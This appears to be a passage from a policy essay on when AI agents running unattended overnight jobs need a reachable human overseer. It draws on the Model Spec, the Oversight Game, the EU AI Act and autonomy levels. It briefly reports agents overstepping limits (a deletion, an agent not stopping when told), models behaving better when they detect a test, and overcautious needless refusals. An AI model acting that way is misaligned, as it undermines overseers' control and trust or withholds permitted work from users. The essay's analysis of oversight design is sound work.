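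Requiring a verified reachable overseer for every long run would mostly delay work that can't do lasting harm, so opponents have the better argument against a rule that broad. But supporters are right that the requirement is justified for a smaller group of jobs, in which a mistake would affect other people, automatic safeguards couldn't fully repair the damage, and the damage would happen slowly enough for a person to step in.

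### A graded trigger

The software can identify those jobs by asking whether the company can undo the worst plausible mistake, whom it would affect, and how long it takes to become permanent. The requirement then depends on the answers:

| Task | Can the company undo a mistake? | Whom would it affect? | Harm time | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Yes | The user | None during the run | Spending cap |
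| Code migration on a branch | Yes, until the merge | The developers | None before the merge | Spending cap, and a review before the merge |
| Production database change | Only while a good backup exists | Every customer | 60 minutes | Reachable overseer while live data change |
| Payments run | Often not | Suppliers and staff | Possibly seconds | Approval before any money leaves |

In the literature search, the agent reads papers and writes a summary. With a $50 spending cap, an overseer would be worth about 60 cents a night. The summary may contain mistakes, but the user can check it in the morning before relying on it.

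A branch is a separate version of a program's code that doesn't affect the product until somebody merges it. The agent can work there all night, even if the migration takes ten hours and changes thousands of files. The most likely loss is wasted money. If the agent wasted $700 going in circles, as in the overnight Codex run, an overseer would be worth about $8 a night, and a lower spending cap would be a cheaper remedy. But if the tests use a password for the live database, the job is no longer confined to the branch. The software should therefore classify a job by the agent's permissions, whatever the user calls it, and classify it again if the agent asks for more.

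The production database change, which is the billing job, justifies an overseer. With a possible loss of $100,000, the benefit is $1,200, far more than the $50 cost. Even if the chance that help works were only 30%, the benefit would be $600. The real cost may be lower, because the colleague needs to be on call only from 3 to 5 a.m., while the agent changes live data. The company could also postpone for a week the job that overwrites the last backup, which would give it days instead of minutes to recover deleted invoices. It would still need the overseer if wrong bills could reach customers overnight.

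The payments run could do the most damage, but an overseer on call would prevent little of it. Suppose each run has a 2% chance of sending $300,000 to the wrong accounts, and a person who reacts afterwards can recover the money only 5% of the time. The overseer then saves an average of $300 a run. A person who checks the list before the money leaves would save an average of $3,000, even if they noticed only half of such mistakes. The agent can prepare the payments overnight without access to the bank, and at 9 a.m. somebody can compare the total and any changed account numbers with the company's records. Nobody has to be on call unless a payment is due before then.

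## Who should apply the rule: the model, the software, the employer or the law

A company can enforce the graded trigger by choosing a model trained to follow it, by building the check into the software that runs the agent, or by making it staff policy. Lawmakers can also require it. These options differ in how much anyone can find out about the overseer.

| Where the rule sits | Information about the overseer | Who can override it | How it fails |
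|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Only what appears in the conversation and in results from tools | The model's developer, and users if the developer allows it | The model accepts a false claim or refuses harmless work |
| The software | Replies, their timing, logins and the result of a trial halt | Whoever administers the software, sometimes the user | People start jobs with other tools |
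| The employer's policy | Rotas, training and authority | Managers | Staff skip the check when a deadline is close |
| The law | Records and accident reports, mostly afterwards | Lawmakers, and regulators who grant exemptions | It comes late, or uses words as vague as "immediately available" |

Suppose the developer in the billing example types "my colleague is on call until 9" and goes to bed. The model has only that sentence as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to model behaviour, a model running inside another company's product can't know whether it has a user separate from the developer. The software can page the colleague and time the reply, but only the employer knows that the colleague left the billing team in March. A regulator might hear of the job only after customers complain.

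The software is the best place for the check, using a list of overseers that the employer keeps up to date. A model trained to make the same check is a useful second safeguard, especially for a freelancer whose laptop has no such software, but it adds little if it relies on the software's record. If the software wrongly passes 5% of unreachable overseers, a model that independently catches half of those reduces the figure to 2.5%, while a model that only reads "overseer confirmed" in the record leaves it at 5%.

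### The scope that an OpenAI model must agree

The Model Spec gives some rules "root" status, which means that neither developers nor users can override them. In the version of 27 October 2025, one root rule requires an agent to work within a scope of autonomy that it has agreed with the user. The scope covers the goals that the agent may pursue, the side effects that the user accepts, and the points at which the agent must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests storing it as a structured record, so that software can enforce and audit it. For the billing job, the record might look like this, with invented values:

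```
OpenAI's fields
  allowed_tools:       test suite, database copy, live database
  latest_time:         9:00 a.m.
  max_cost:            $50
  tool_constraints:    live database from 3:00 to 5:00 a.m. only; no deletions
  additional_details:  ask before switching customers to the new database

Fields that a reachability rule would add
  overseer:            colleague on the billing team
  last_confirmed:      10:50 p.m.
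  reply_within:        20 minutes
  if_no_reply:         finish the current table, then work on the copy only
```

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents must keep to the same limits and obey the same stop orders, so the agent can't get around a restriction by handing the work to another agent. Even if exceeding the scope would help the user, the agent must ask first and can't treat silence as approval.

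The Model Spec therefore requires an agreement at the start and a time limit, but nobody has to be reachable in between. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to book a business trip to London, and it proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit. The user could agree and then switch off their phone, and the agent would still be following the rule. The billing developer could likewise agree at 11 p.m. to a timer that ends at 9 a.m. The ban on deletions would keep the invoices from being deleted, but the agent could convert them wrongly for two hours without leaving its scope.

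A shorter timer would come closer to a reachability rule, and one that ran out after 50 minutes would work like the lease described earlier. But the Model Spec sets no maximum length. It also warns against scopes so narrow that users must keep confirming trivial actions, because users may then start to approve everything automatically. Naming an overseer and a reply deadline would avoid some of those confirmations.

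OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares it with the August version, describes a new root-level principle on human oversight. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and must follow orders to pause or abandon a task. An agent that obeyed this principle would have stopped when Summer Yue told it to, if it received the message. But the principle does not require anyone to be available to intervene. The comparison mentions no change to the shutdown timer.

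The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also lowers the duty to limit side effects from root to user level, so a user can explicitly waive it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted this but relayed an AI model's assessment that little changes in practice, since users could already authorise such effects.

All this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges the models it sells do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

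### How to test whether a model follows the rule

No developer appears to have published a test of whether a model limits unattended work when its overseer is unreachable. Researchers could build one from matched tasks that differ only in the evidence about the overseer:

| Evidence about the overseer | Live billing migration | Literature search |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed: the software's record shows a reply and a successful trial halt | Start | Start |
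| Claimed: the user writes that a colleague is on call | Request a check, and work on a copy meanwhile | Start |
| Absent: the user writes that everyone is asleep | Work on a copy only, or refuse | Start |

The test needs two scores:

unsafe start rate = unsafe starts / dangerous jobs without a confirmed overseer

needless refusal rate = needless refusals / all jobs that should have started.

A model that refused every job would never start a dangerous one without a confirmed overseer, but it would also refuse every job it should accept. Even a low rate of needless refusals can be a nuisance, because dangerous jobs are rare. Suppose that 10 jobs in 1,000 are dangerous and have no confirmed overseer. A model that stops nine of them but also refuses 2% of the other 990 would refuse about 29 jobs, 20 of them needlessly, and users would soon learn that most refusals are mistakes.

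A developer could use similar tasks for training, rewarding the right response and penalising an unsafe start more heavily than a needless refusal. The wording has to vary, or the model may learn to treat the phrase "overseer confirmed" as permission for anything. Some tasks should include a forged record pasted into a user's message, which the model should treat as an unverified claim. Others should begin with a confirmed overseer who stops answering hours later, after compaction has removed the original instructions. The developer should reserve some kinds of task for the test.

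Good test results would still leave some doubt. A model with no unsafe starts in 300 tests could still make one about 1% of the time, or 100 times in 10,000 dangerous jobs. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), calls for evaluations that still work when this happens. Under the Model Spec, models should treat side effects as real even in an apparent simulation, but a model might not follow that instruction either. The software should therefore hold back the passwords however well the model scores.

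### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) used game theory to study how an agent could learn when to defer to a person. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent then chooses to act on its own ("play") or to "ask", and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
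| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The main theorem states that if the agent benefits from asking less, the human does not lose by it. This depends on two assumptions. One is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which each player's long-run value is the sum of a shared part, Φ, and a private part that the player's own behaviour can't change:

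agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the agent switches from asking to playing at one point and gains 3 units. Its private part has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3, and the human receives the same 3 units. If the human's private part also rises by 1, because there are fewer questions to answer, the human gains 4. But if it falls by 5, the human loses 2. The second assumption, called the ask burden, is meant to exclude such losses and reflects the idea that answering questions is a burden on the human.

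Both assumptions are hard to meet. Overman and Bayati present them as specifications that a designer should meet by setting the right costs and penalties, not as facts about existing agents. They also prove that if both players share a reward that penalises safety violations and interruptions, there is a safe pair of strategies that needs the least oversight. With that pair, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy while keeping the outcome safe.

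In a simple demonstration, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid, and then researchers put lava in its way. The simulated human didn't know the agent's goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the human near the lava, the human learned to oversee it there, and the agent reached its goal without a safety violation.

The main experiment used ToolEmu, a set of simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models learned separately, one as the agent and the other as the human. Safety violations fell, and the models concentrated their questions and checks on risky steps. This suggests that training can teach an agent when to ask. However, the "human" was a language model that was always available, unlike a real overseer.

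The game has no separate option for an absent human. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that people can't always be available, but they treat absence as an implicit choice about whether to oversee. A sleeping overseer therefore counts as one who trusts the agent, and the action goes ahead, whereas a reachability rule would block it.

The difference can be expensive. Suppose that the agent asks before a step that has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 loss. The overseer catches every mistake when present but is absent 20% of the time. If silence counts as trust, the expected loss is

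0.2 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $2,000.

If the agent instead postpones the step until morning whenever nobody answers, and each delay costs $200, the expected cost is 0.2 × $200 = $40.

The human in the game also can't stop an agent that chooses to play. The researchers left out forced intervention so they could study what makes an agent defer voluntarily.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to provide an overseer, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,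 training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act requires a stop button and oversight during use, which suggests that somebody must be able to intervene while the system is running. But it sets no response time and does not require a check that the overseer is reachable. It also lets the oversight measures vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

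An agent that ranks job applicants overnight doesn't need anyone available at 3 a.m. if a recruiter reviews the ranking in the morning before any rejections go out. If the agent sends the rejections itself, a stop button that nobody can press until 9 a.m. provides little effective oversight. It is therefore reasonable to read the Act as requiring real-time availability for some high-risk systems, but the Act does not state this requirement, and no court can settle the question until the duties apply. The billing migration would probably not count as high-risk, which leaves the decision to the employer. Germany's law on driverless vehicles shows that lawmakers can be more specific.

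### International principles and levels of autonomy

The Singapore Consensus, which is not a law, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Summer Yue. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility and human oversight. Listing the last two separately makes sense because a working halt command is useless while the overseer is asleep, and Yue had the opposite problem of being available without a working halt command. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that no single organisation can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, the companies that use the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects.

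A regulator would also need a way to describe how independently an agent works. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, based on the user's role:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent takes the lead and asks the user for advice and preferences.
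4. Approver: the user's main role is to approve what the agent proposes.
5. Observer: the user watches the agent work.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of its abilities, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before each action. They suggest that an independent body could issue certificates describing how an agent behaves.

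The levels describe the user's role, but not whether anyone is available to fill it. If the approver of a level 4 agent falls asleep, the agent either waits or acts without approval. The framework also allows the user to be another AI agent, so the approver could be an AI manager like the one in Blahunka's overnight run. For unattended work, a certificate should therefore also state whether a person must be reachable and how long the agent may continue without one.

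### Is a refusal paternalistic?

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A developer who understands the billing program and accepts the risk of an overnight run might reasonably resent a model that refuses to start. The October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide.

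日本時事新聞 describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user who once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. Under the Model Spec, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception rather than order the cake at once or flatly refuse. It could ask the same question of a developer who sets an overseer rule at 5 p.m. and wants to skip it at 11.

This approach works well when the user bears the loss. The overnight Codex run wasted only the user's money, and a warning would have respected the user's choice better than a refusal. But the PocketOS deletion also hurt car rental companies, and the billing developer can't accept a risk on behalf of customers who might receive wrong bills. Refusing to put those customers at risk is no more paternalistic than refusing to swing a crane's load over a crowded street. The Oversight Game's theorem covers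 only the human player, so it doesn't protect those customers either.

Opponents can reply that the model usually knows less about these customers than the developer does. It may not know that the company has a second backup, or that another team checks every bill before it goes out. A model that refuses because it lacks such facts will often be wrong. The current Model Spec leaves much of this decision to the user. According to 日本時事新聞, side effects that harm other people beyond accepted norms require explicit and specific permission. But because this is a user-level rule, the user can give that permission without the people at risk having any say.

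The third-party argument justifies the weak form of the rule. Under this form, the model holds back only the steps that could do lasting harm to other people and explains which confirmation is missing. The developer should not be able to waive that confirmation alone at 11 p.m., but a manager accountable to the customers could, provided the manager's name is recorded. A freelancer with no colleague could stay up for the two hours of live changes or move them to the daytime.
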